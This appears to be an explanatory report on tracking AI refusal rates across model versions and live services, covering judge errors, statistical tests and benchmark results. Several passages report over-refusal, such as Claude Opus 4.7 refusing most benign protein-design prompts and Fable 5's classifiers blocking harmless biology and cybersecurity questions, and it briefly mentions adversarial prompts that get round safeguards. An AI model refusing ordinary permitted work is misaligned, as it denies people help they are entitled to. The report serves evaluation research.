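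The study doesn't show what the other responses contained. Some may have been safe general answers, while others may have been attempts to help that were incomplete or chemically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve. A tester who sees this pattern should therefore read a sample of the unexplained responses to find out whether the model gave only safe information or tried to help and failed.

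### Safe completions

Developers have also begun training models to give safe partial answers to some requests that earlier models would have refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.

OpenAI had previously trained its models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. In the researchers' example, the older model o3 answered a technical question about lighting fireworks from a distance but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. Its decision depended too much on wording, since an answer would have given the user the same information either way. All-or-nothing training is especially awkward for biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions may be dangerous.

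The new method teaches a model to choose among three kinds of response. It can answer harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects, it can give general information without practical instructions, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. If even that would be unsafe, it can refuse, briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

During training, the model receives a reward for each response:

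$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ is the safety score, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. A refusal with useful alternatives can also earn a high reward, because suggesting them counts as helpful.

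At the same time, OpenAI changed the criterion in its policy on illegal activities from whether a user was asking for advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but it should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. These models differ in many ways, so the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version did better on ambiguous requests and about as well on malicious ones overall, though it did slightly worse on those about illegal activities. Among safe responses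 to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale.

On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3. Responses can therefore move away from bare refusal while remaining safe, and a refusal suite's results might misrepresent that change.

OpenAI's automatic grader applied OpenAI's own policy, which now allowed more general information, so some answers might have counted as safe only because the rules had changed. Ratings from human reviewers, who did not see the policy, make this somewhat less of a concern. In a sample of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85% for o3. For the two smaller models, the figures were 90% with safe completions and 87% with refusal training.

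If safe overviews replace some refusals and some dangerous answers, the refusal rate and the amount of harmful help will both fall. How a suite would count the overviews depends on its labelling scheme. If a model describes common methods of car theft in general terms and explains how owners can protect their cars, these are the likely labels:

| Scheme | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Not a refusal |
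| SORRY-Bench | Refusal, unless the overview gives substantial direct help |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Safe compliance |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Indirect refusal or partial compliance, depending on the detail |

Developers' current reports, including OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra, show the same change in emphasis. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate on harmful requests, which can count safe answers as well as refusals. However, OpenAI still reports refusal rates for its adversarial cybersecurity tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

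Refusals are also becoming more elaborate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals. These responses still don't help with the harmful request, but a judge trained on short apologies might label them as compliance.

### How scoring errors create a false trend

Two quantities describe a refusal judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly labels as something else. The refusal rate that the tester sees is then:

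$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of requests and the judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%. The observed refusal rate is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 89.2%, which is close to the true rate.

The developer then softens the model's refusals so that they include explanations and alternatives. The model still refuses 90% of requests, but the judge misclassifies more of these refusals as help, which lowers the judge's sensitivity to 85%. The observed refusal rate becomes 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 77.5%.

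The tester would report a fall of almost 12 points in a rate that hadn't changed. A larger suite wouldn't prevent the mistake. With 400 requests, the Wilson intervals would be about 86% to 92% for the first wave and 73% to 81% for the second, so the fall would look well established.

Errors in the other direction have less effect on the observed rate when refusals are common. If specificity fell from 90% to 50% because the model began to apologise before helping, the observed rate would rise only from 89.2% to 93.2%, since only a tenth of the responses are not refusals. But that small rise would be more worrying, because the judge would be counting half of the responses that gave help as refusals.

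If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the second wave, this gives (0.775 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 90%. The error rates have to come from the current wave, because using the old sensitivity of 98% would give about 77% and leave the false trend in place.

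Measuring sensitivity accurately takes many human labels. If the judge identified 85 of 100 responses that people had labeled as refusals, its sensitivity would be uncertain by about seven points either way. That alone would make the corrected refusal rate uncertain by about eight points. With 400 labeled refusals, the uncertainty would be about four points.

### Keeping scores comparable

The tester should use the same judge throughout, including its model file, instructions, settings and definition of refusal. Xie and colleagues point out that updates to commercial models make results hard to reproduce. Schwinn and colleagues report that sending harmful text to commercial models for labelling often led to account suspensions. Running an open model on the tester's own hardware avoids both problems.

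In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SORRY-Bench's trained Mistral judge, with one fixed instruction, to compare altered versions of three open models. They also developed a quicker check based on a model's internal activity as it processes harmful prompts, which doesn't require generating or labelling any responses. Across 18 models, its results correlated with the judge's at 0.934. But the check needs access to a model's internals, and they calibrated it with labels from the same judge, so it can inherit that judge's errors.

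Keeping the judge fixed won't prevent the false trend in the worked example, where the responses changed and the judge stayed the same. An old judge may become less accurate as models refuse in new ways, and the tester will eventually need a better one.

The tester should save the full text of every response, not just its label, along with the request, date and model version, so that a new judge can label the earlier waves too. Suppose the old judge gave a refusal rate of 90% in June and a new one gives 84% in July. If the new judge gives 85% for June's responses, five points of the six-point drop come from the change of judge.

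People should also label a sample from every wave, without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which wave each response comes from. Including some responses from earlier waves shows whether the labelers' standards have changed. If refusals are common, the labelers should read every response that the judge did not label as a refusal, plus a random sample of those that it did. In the worked example with 400 requests, the judge labels 90 second-wave responses as something other than refusals, and reading them would show that 54 are refusals.

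The random sample of responses the judge labelled as refusals is still necessary, because it can reveal harmful help that the judge missed. Reviewers can also sort the sample into outright refusals, safe partial answers and harmful help. Counting each type in every wave makes it possible to tell a move towards safe completions from a failing safeguard.

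## The same suite run on successive model versions

When a developer releases a new model, testers can send it the same requests they sent the previous version and compare the responses one by one. If the settings and scoring stay the same, a consistent difference comes from the new model or from the filters around it.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI then offered through its developer interface. The researchers gave all four the same 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled the responses by hand. They also sent each question inside a widely shared prompt designed to get round safeguards.

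| Model | Direct answers, March | Direct answers, June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, adversarial prompt | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, adversarial prompt | 100% | 96% |

The fall in GPT-4's answer rate on the plain questions is too large to attribute to chance, with Wilson intervals of 14% to 30% in March and 2% to 11% in June. GPT-3.5's intervals overlap (1% to 7% and 4% to 15%), so the evidence that it became more willing to answer is weak. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they could examine only the models' responses.

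GPT-4's refusals also became shorter. In one example, the March version gave a paragraph of reasons, while the June version gave only a brief apology. The average response shrank from over 600 characters to about 140. This kind of change in style can mislead an automatic judge, so labelling by hand was sensible.

On another task, the researchers compared GPT-3.5's answers to opinion-poll questions both between versions and between two runs of the same version. The March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Two runs of the same version differed in only 2.8% of cases for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% reflects a real difference between versions. The same check on the sensitive questions would have helped show whether GPT-3.5's six-point rise was real.

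### How RefusalBench works

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on protein design, a field in which legitimate and dangerous research can look much alike. Their 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple set the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, but the targets carry different risks:

- A benign prompt concerns an ordinary human protein.
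- A borderline prompt concerns a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- A dual-use prompt concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

If a model answers the benign prompt but refuses the dual-use one, the target is the likely reason. The match isn't perfect, because the wording also varies a little in the paper's example triple.

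In May 2026 the team sent every prompt to every model five times, at temperature 0.7 and with the same short system prompt. Six requests timed out, leaving 13,389 responses. Three AI judges labelled nearly all of them as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive. An indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a narrower one. The team chose the judges so that none rated a model from its own company. It used the majority label, or the most restrictive label if all three judges disagreed.

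A separate set of 15 positive controls contained requests for plainly harmful work with no medical or defensive purpose. The team expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time. All four Claude models refused in all 75 runs, as did GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once.

Refusal rates on the main prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 94.6% for Kimi. Kimi barely distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones. It refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its Youden's J (the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones) was only 0.04. Grok refused less than half of all prompts but had the highest J, at 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of dual-use prompts and partially complied with another 64%, which a yes-or-no label would not have shown.

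J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable here because these prompts keep a legitimate research setting. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to decide which refusals were justified.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

The 19 models included three successive versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large general model.

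| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Based on the majority result over five runs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The paper's discussion describes all 23 as benign, but its detailed breakdown lists 21 as benign and two as borderline.

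Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration rather than a safety improvement. They are right that biologists are worse off, since refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. But the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the suite could not have recorded an improvement there. It also included no disguised requests, so it didn't test whether Opus 4.7 had become harder to trick.

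### McNemar's test

Because every version received the same prompts, each prompt gives a pair of results for any two versions. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs in which one version refuses and the other complies. Pairs in which both versions do the same thing give no information about the direction of change.

Let $n_{01}$ be the number of pairs in which only the newer version refuses, and $n_{10}$ the number in which only the older one does. If neither version is stricter, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

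$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

The 1 in the numerator corrects for small counts. If the versions are equally strict, a result above 3.84 comes up less than about 5% of the time.

Weidener and colleagues matched individual runs, giving 703 pairs for each comparison. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 agreed in 590 pairs. Opus 4.7 alone refused in 112, and Opus 4.6 alone refused in one, so the McNemar statistic with continuity correction is 110² / 113, or about 107. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed in six pairs, three in each direction, for a statistic of 0.17.

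This calculation treats five runs of one prompt as five independent observations, which they aren't. Five runs of the 23 newly refused prompts would make 115 pairs, so the 112 disagreements are largely the same 23 counted five times. It is safer to count each prompt once, which gives 23 against 0. With counts this small, one can work out the probability directly. The chance that 23 coin tosses all land the same way is

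$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.0000002$$

The repeated runs exaggerated the strength of the evidence, but the conclusion survives easily.

Prompts in the same triple are also related because they share a task, but this doesn't matter here because the 23 prompts come from 23 different triples. Each of the 21 benign prompts has its own triple, and the two borderline ones are scripting tasks, a type in which no benign prompt changed. A much harsher check treats each of the suite's eight types of task as a single observation. It still gives seven increases and no decreases, with Opus 4.6 already refusing everything of the eighth type. The probability is then about 0.016.

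The test requires the number of requests whose outcome changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the two overall refusal rates. Suppose a model's refusals fall from 380 to 370 in a suite of 400 requests. If the new version answers ten requests that the old one refused and refuses none that the old one answered, $p$ is 0.002. If it answers 20 that the old one refused and refuses ten that the old one answered, the overall rates are the same as in the first case, but $p$ is 0.10. A published comparison should therefore give both counts.

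The rates published in the 2023 study are enough to set limits on $p$. GPT-4 went from 21 direct answers in March to five. Even if all five were answers to questions it had refused in March, 21 questions would have changed from answered to refused and five the other way, which gives $p$ below 0.003. GPT-3.5 went from two direct answers to eight, so $p$ lies between 0.03 (six changes against none) and 0.11 (eight against two).

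A small net change in a score can also hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by about four points between March and June 2023, but 12% of its answers changed.

### A stricter model or a stricter filter

Opus 4.7 refused more in the test, but this doesn't show that Anthropic trained it to. A filter in front of the model could have the same effect, and several details suggest there was one. The judges' panel recorded safety policy as the reason for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 matched on all 141 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same refusal rates at every risk level. Separately trained models would probably have differed on at least a few prompts, so a shared filter is a more plausible explanation.

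Weidener and colleagues also tested 36 of the prompts under four other system prompts. Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% under all four. Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0% to 87% when the system prompt told it to refuse anything doubtful. The researchers conclude that their Claude results describe Anthropic's whole access path, not only the model. If a filter caused the increase, Anthropic could reverse it without releasing a new model.

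The service used to reach a model can greatly affect the results. *Add Claude Opus 4.8 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)* (VibeCodingScientist, 2026), from the project's own records, reports that Amazon's Bedrock cloud service applied an extra filter to protein-engineering prompts for Claude, including those about human proteins. The team therefore reached the Claude models through another service, OpenRouter. If the team had used Bedrock for one version and OpenRouter for the next, it could have recorded a large change that had nothing to do with the models.

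Running all the versions in one sweep kept the judges and settings the same. But the sweep compared the versions as they were available to customers in May 2026. If Anthropic had changed the filters on Opus 4.5 since its launch, the results wouldn't show how strict it was originally.

The paper also defines its main measure, strict refusal, inconsistently. The measure covers direct refusals and non-responsive answers in the methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in the results section. According to a supplement, the main test included all three. The choice of definition hardly changes Claude's refusal rate, since almost all of its refusals were direct, but GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on dual-use prompts is 31% under the first definition, 42% under the second and 46% under the third.

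In the system-prompt experiment, the definition of refusal mattered even more. One of the replacement judges applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the responses it graded, although many contained long technical answers. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93% if non-responsive answers counted as refusals and 15% if they didn't. Anyone extending the series should go back to the five original labels and apply one definition throughout.

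### Adding Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and Applied Scientific Intelligence tested it the next day. According to the live results table on the *RefusalBench* page, the model refused 57% of benign prompts, 93% of borderline ones and 100% of dual-use ones. Opus 4.8 seems to have undone almost half of the increase in over-refusal that came with Opus 4.7.

But by then, two of the three judges were no longer available by the original routes. The team replaced NVIDIA's model with Microsoft's Phi-4 and reached Cohere's Command R+ through a different provider. Applied Scientific Intelligence warns readers to bear this in mind when comparing results. The change probably had little effect on Claude's scores, because most of its refusals are empty responses with a refusal marker, which leave the judges little to decide. The team could check this by having the new panel relabel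 the saved responses from Opus 4.7.

The project's configuration sends the positive controls for Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, whose filter catches even harmless protein prompts sent to Claude. A perfect score on these controls is therefore poor evidence about the model or Anthropic's own safeguards. The 100% score on dual-use prompts is better evidence because those prompts went through OpenRouter.

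The website also calculates J using the positive controls in place of the dual-use prompts in the paper's main analysis. The two versions agree for Claude, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro, J is 0.13 in the paper's main ranking and 0.92 on the website. A reader who treated the first figure as May's result and the second as a later month's would report a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

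### Eight models and two groups of raters

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them text only and half with an image. The researchers sent these prompts to four models and later to the models' four successors. Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and flagged generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that." They gave 82,256 ratings across the two phases.

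Ford and colleagues conclude that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often and were easier to draw into harmful responses, while the Pixtral and Qwen models became slightly safer. The counts in their appendix make it possible to check this. All percentages here are shares of ratings:

| Model | Generic refusal | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
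| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 26.9% |

Generic refusals fell sharply for GPT and Claude. For GPT-5, this may largely be a change of style, because OpenAI trained it to give safe partial answers and to explain its refusals. Raters put 73% of their GPT-5 scores in the "not at all harmful" group without flagging a generic refusal. That group could include both refusals with explanations and harmless answers, so the table doesn't show how often GPT-5 declined to give substantive help.

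Whether the newer GPT model was more harmful depends on how severe a response must be to count as harmful. The published attack success rates closely match the share of ratings that were at least "mildly harmful", a level the rating guide defines as minor and negligible. GPT got worse by that standard, but if only moderate or greater harm counts, its rate fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. Claude got worse by both standards.

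In the appendix to Ford and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus both have higher rates of generic refusals than Claude in the first phase, and Qwen Omni has a higher rate in the second. This contradicts their claim that Claude models had the highest rate in both phases, which they use to explain Claude's low harm scores.

The paper has two incompatible sets of results for the first phase. The text gives success rates for attacks on GPT-4o of 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. The changes the paper reports between model generations match the appendix. With the figures in the text, the success rate of text-only attacks on GPT would have risen by about 22 points, but the paper reports a four-point fall. The appendix is more reliable because its rates agree with the underlying counts, but the researchers need to correct one of the sets.

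A more basic problem is that the raters changed along with the models. Seventeen people rated the first phase and 12 rated the second. The statistical analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. If the second group was slightly more likely to call a response mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse even if their responses were no more harmful. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful.

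The analysis includes a term for each rater's severity, but it can't fully separate differences between the two groups of raters from differences between the two generations of models. Harsher raters in the second phase could explain part of the rise for GPT and Claude, whose responses were more often near the boundary. They can't explain all the changes, because Pixtral and Qwen scored better in that phase.

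The number of ratings per response also fell, from about 16 to 12. This matters less, because it affects the precision of each score more than its direction. The 82,256 ratings don't make this an unusually precise test of the models, because they cover only 5,808 responses, one from each model to each prompt. The researchers would have gained more by asking the second group to rate a few hundred of the first phase's responses, without telling them which phase each response came from.

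### What developers publish

Developers often compare a new model with an earlier one in its system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards from 2026 illustrate how hard it is to turn these comparisons into a series:

| New model | Compared with | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Self-harm conversations: 94% appropriate responses, up from 64% | Child-safety topics: 0.04% refused, down from 0.67% |
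| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Previous models | Similar, with some regressions on suicide and self-harm | Very low over-refusal |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Comparable | Among the lowest over-refusal of recent models |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 and other recent models | Somewhat more undesirable responses to single messages | Rare over-refusal |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The summary attributes the 30-point rise on self-harm to updated graders that test for additional concerns, such as whether the model refers people to crisis services. If Anthropic scored both models with the new graders, the two figures can be compared with each other but not with older results for Opus 4.6. If it used the new graders only for Mythos Preview, the rise reflects changes in both the model and the graders.

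Verbal comparisons between successive models can hide a gradual decline. If each of five releases refuses one percentage point fewer harmful requests than the one before, developers can fairly call each model comparable to its predecessor, yet the fifth is five points below the model that preceded the first. Developers could avoid this by rerunning the suite on the same older model for every release and including the results in each model card.

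Developers can also change what they permit. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it kept the safeguards of Fable 5 but allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. A suite that labeled both kinds of search as harmful would show fewer refusals, even though the system was following the new policy. The tester should keep the old labels for continuity and report the newly permitted requests separately.

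Results also depend on whether the tester's access path includes the system prompt. Anthropic says that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with Mythos 5's regressions on self-harm. It later found that the safety instructions in that prompt also improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A tester who used the developer interface without the prompt might find a regression that most users of the website would never encounter.

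Fable 5 also shows how much a reported over-refusal rate depends on the topics tested. Anthropic reported very little over-refusal on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI found the same product refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. Both findings can be true because the classifiers covered biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had said it tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

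When those classifiers fired, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and testers scored the results differently. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure. This choice can greatly change an over-refusal rate. Suppose the classifiers divert 100 of 400 harmless requests and the older model answers 90 of them. The rate is 25% if every diversion counts as a refusal, but only 2.5% if the tester scores what the user finally receives. Both rates are useful, and a tester who records which model answered can calculate either later.

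Figures from a system card may go out of date before the next version appears. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the later card, says that false positives had become less of a problem by then. Comparing the two versions' launch figures would count any improvement Anthropic had already made to Fable 5 as an improvement in Fable 5.1.

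### Bridging a break in the series

Testers eventually have to replace some prompts, a judge or a definition. They can measure the effect of the replacement with a bridge, which means running the old and new suites side by side on the same models. Weidener and colleagues' versioning policy provides for "bridge snapshots" when a major change would otherwise make new results incomparable with earlier ones.

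If only the scoring changes, the tester can link old and new results by rescoring saved responses. New prompts require new runs, so the old models must still be available. Two of RefusalBench's judging arrangements disappeared within weeks, so there may be little time to make the comparison. It is best to do it as soon as the new suite is ready, before retiring anything.

One model is not enough for a bridge, because a harder set of prompts rarely affects all models equally. In this invented example, three unchanged models take both suites on the same day:

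| Model | Refusal rate, old suite | Refusal rate, new suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 96.1% | −1.9 points |
| Moderate | 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 points |
| Permissive | 60% | 42.9% | −17.1 points |

A tester who had bridged the suites using only the moderate model might add 8.2 points to every new score, which would give the strict model a refusal rate of over 104%. The pattern is simpler in odds (the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses). The new suite halves the odds for all three models, from 49 to 24.5 for the strict one, 9 to 4.5 for the moderate one and 1.5 to 0.75 for the permissive one.

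The tester can use this rule to convert later results. If a new model refuses 85% of requests in the new suite, its odds are 85/15, or 5.67. Doubling them gives 11.33, which corresponds to about 92% on the old suite. Real results will be less tidy, and the rule may fail for a model that refuses far more often for some harms than for others. The tester should check the rule on a few models that weren't used to derive it, preferably within each harm category. If no simple rule fits, the tester should start a new series and mark the break.

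Converted scores are also less precise than direct ones. With 400 requests in each suite, the 8.2-point gap for the moderate model has a margin of error of about five points, so a two- or three-point change across the break would be too small to detect. Using more models and requests narrows the margin.

A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the suite gradually. If 300 of the 400 requests stay the same, the tester can compare two versions on those 300 with McNemar's test, without conversion. The 100 new requests can enter the main comparison one release later, once two versions have received them.

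Including an open-weight model in every run also helps, because the tester can keep its files unchanged for years. If its refusal rate changes by more than ordinary run-to-run variation, the cause must be a change in the prompts, the settings or the judge. The model should refuse a moderate share of requests. Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight control in RefusalBench, refused only 0.1%, so a change to the suite that made refusals less likely would barely have lowered its rate.

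## Regular monitoring of live services

Testing each new release misses whatever a developer changes between releases, such as a filter or a system prompt. Outside testers have to run the same suite on a schedule to catch those changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system that does this.

### How AI Watchman works

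The team took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia articles. They used a fixed version of each article so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

In each wave, AI Watchman prompts a model to repeat every article and searches the responses for refusal phrases. This search misses refusals in unfamiliar words. The team tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, the last in both English and Chinese. A wave took about ten days, so they scheduled one every two weeks. They also ran the articles every week through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a stand-alone classifier.

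AI Watchman uses harmless texts, so it demonstrates a method of detecting change but does not measure how often models refuse harmful requests. A model that won't repeat an article about abortion may still answer questions about it.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek and the moderation endpoint in between. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But GPT-4.1 cited the article's length as a reason in about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5, so they account for nearly all of the difference. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer articles.

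Some waves were incomplete, which created at least one false change in a refusal rate. DeepSeek refused between 94 and 98 of 3,774 English records in each of five complete waves. On 29 August 2025 its refusal rate rose from 2.5% to 4.7%, but that wave had only 1,480 records, and the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. Only seven articles ever switched between an answer and a refusal in English, so almost all of the increase must have come from which articles the wave included.

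The same problem affects one of the project's main findings. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, but the August wave was also incomplete, with 2,650 records. If the topic had ten articles in both waves, refusals rose from two to six. Even if those four articles were the only ones whose result changed, McNemar's test gives a $p$ of 0.125, which is weak evidence for a topic that stood out among 421.

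### Testing the abortion finding

In the wave dated 2 September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. The increase came from two articles, apparently out of ten: "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-5's stated reason was that they contained dangerous procedural details and medical instructions. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate in the same category reached 30%, or three articles.

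Since single runs are unstable, Dai and colleagues sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Earlier result on GPT-4.1 | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these articles consistently by then, but not that it had become stricter, because nobody had run the articles 100 times before the apparent change. Single runs can be misleading. AI Watchman had recorded no refusals for "Anti-abortion movements", an article that GPT-4.1 refused in three-quarters of the reruns.

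The earlier waves provide some indirect evidence. If GPT-4.1 had always explicitly refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, the chance of no such refusal in three earlier waves would be about 0.2%, or about 1.4% in two waves if the incomplete wave left the article out. A real change is therefore more likely than not, although the team picked this article because GPT-4.1 had just refused it, and a few of the 3,121 articles will show a misleading pattern by chance.

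A better control would have been an unrelated article as long as "Abortion". GPT-4.1 often cited length, so without such an article the team couldn't tell whether the subject was responsible.

The evidence for GPT-5 is much weaker because all the reruns used GPT-4.1. GPT-5's rise comes from just two responses, and Metaxa and Engler report that its rate returned to baseline a week later. OpenAI may have briefly changed something, or two borderline articles may have happened to get refusals in the same wave.

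Dai and colleagues suggest why the models might have changed, but acknowledge that they are speculating. They note that Texas legislators were then debating a bill against abortion medication, which passed on 3 September, and they link the Israel result to news about Gaza. AI Watchman dates a response by when its batch finished, so some of the responses dated 2 September may be days older. With 421 social issues on the list, there will also nearly always be one that was in the news when its refusal rate changed. Only evidence from inside OpenAI, such as a dated record of policy changes, could establish the cause.

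### Why most alarms can be false

Fortnightly testing gives 26 waves a year, and comparing each of 52 categories with a baseline in each wave makes 1,352 comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 68 of them would seem to show a change even if the model never changed. Monitoring five models would produce about 340 false alarms a year. Exact tests on small categories produce somewhat fewer, because their possible p-values rarely fall exactly at 5%.

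Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common way of monitoring an AI judge, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level on recent data whenever a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem in daily monitoring of other machine-learning systems. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons suppressed the false alarms but made real changes harder to detect.

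For 1,352 comparisons, the strictest correction would set the significance threshold at about 0.00004. If a model answered all ten requests in a category in one wave and refused all ten in the next, McNemar's test would give a $p$ of 0.002, so even this complete reversal would not count as significant.

A control chart is more practical. Factories have used these charts for about a century to tell ordinary variation from a fault. The tester plots each wave's refusal rate and investigates any point outside limits set three standard deviations from the usual rate. For a rate $\bar{p}$ over $n$ independent responses, the textbook limits are

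$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

If the rate is normally distributed, an unchanged service will fall outside the limits in 0.27% of waves. That would reduce the 68 false alarms to about four. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) notes that designers often think in terms of the average run length instead, the average number of points before a false alarm. Here it is 1/0.0027, or about 370 waves.

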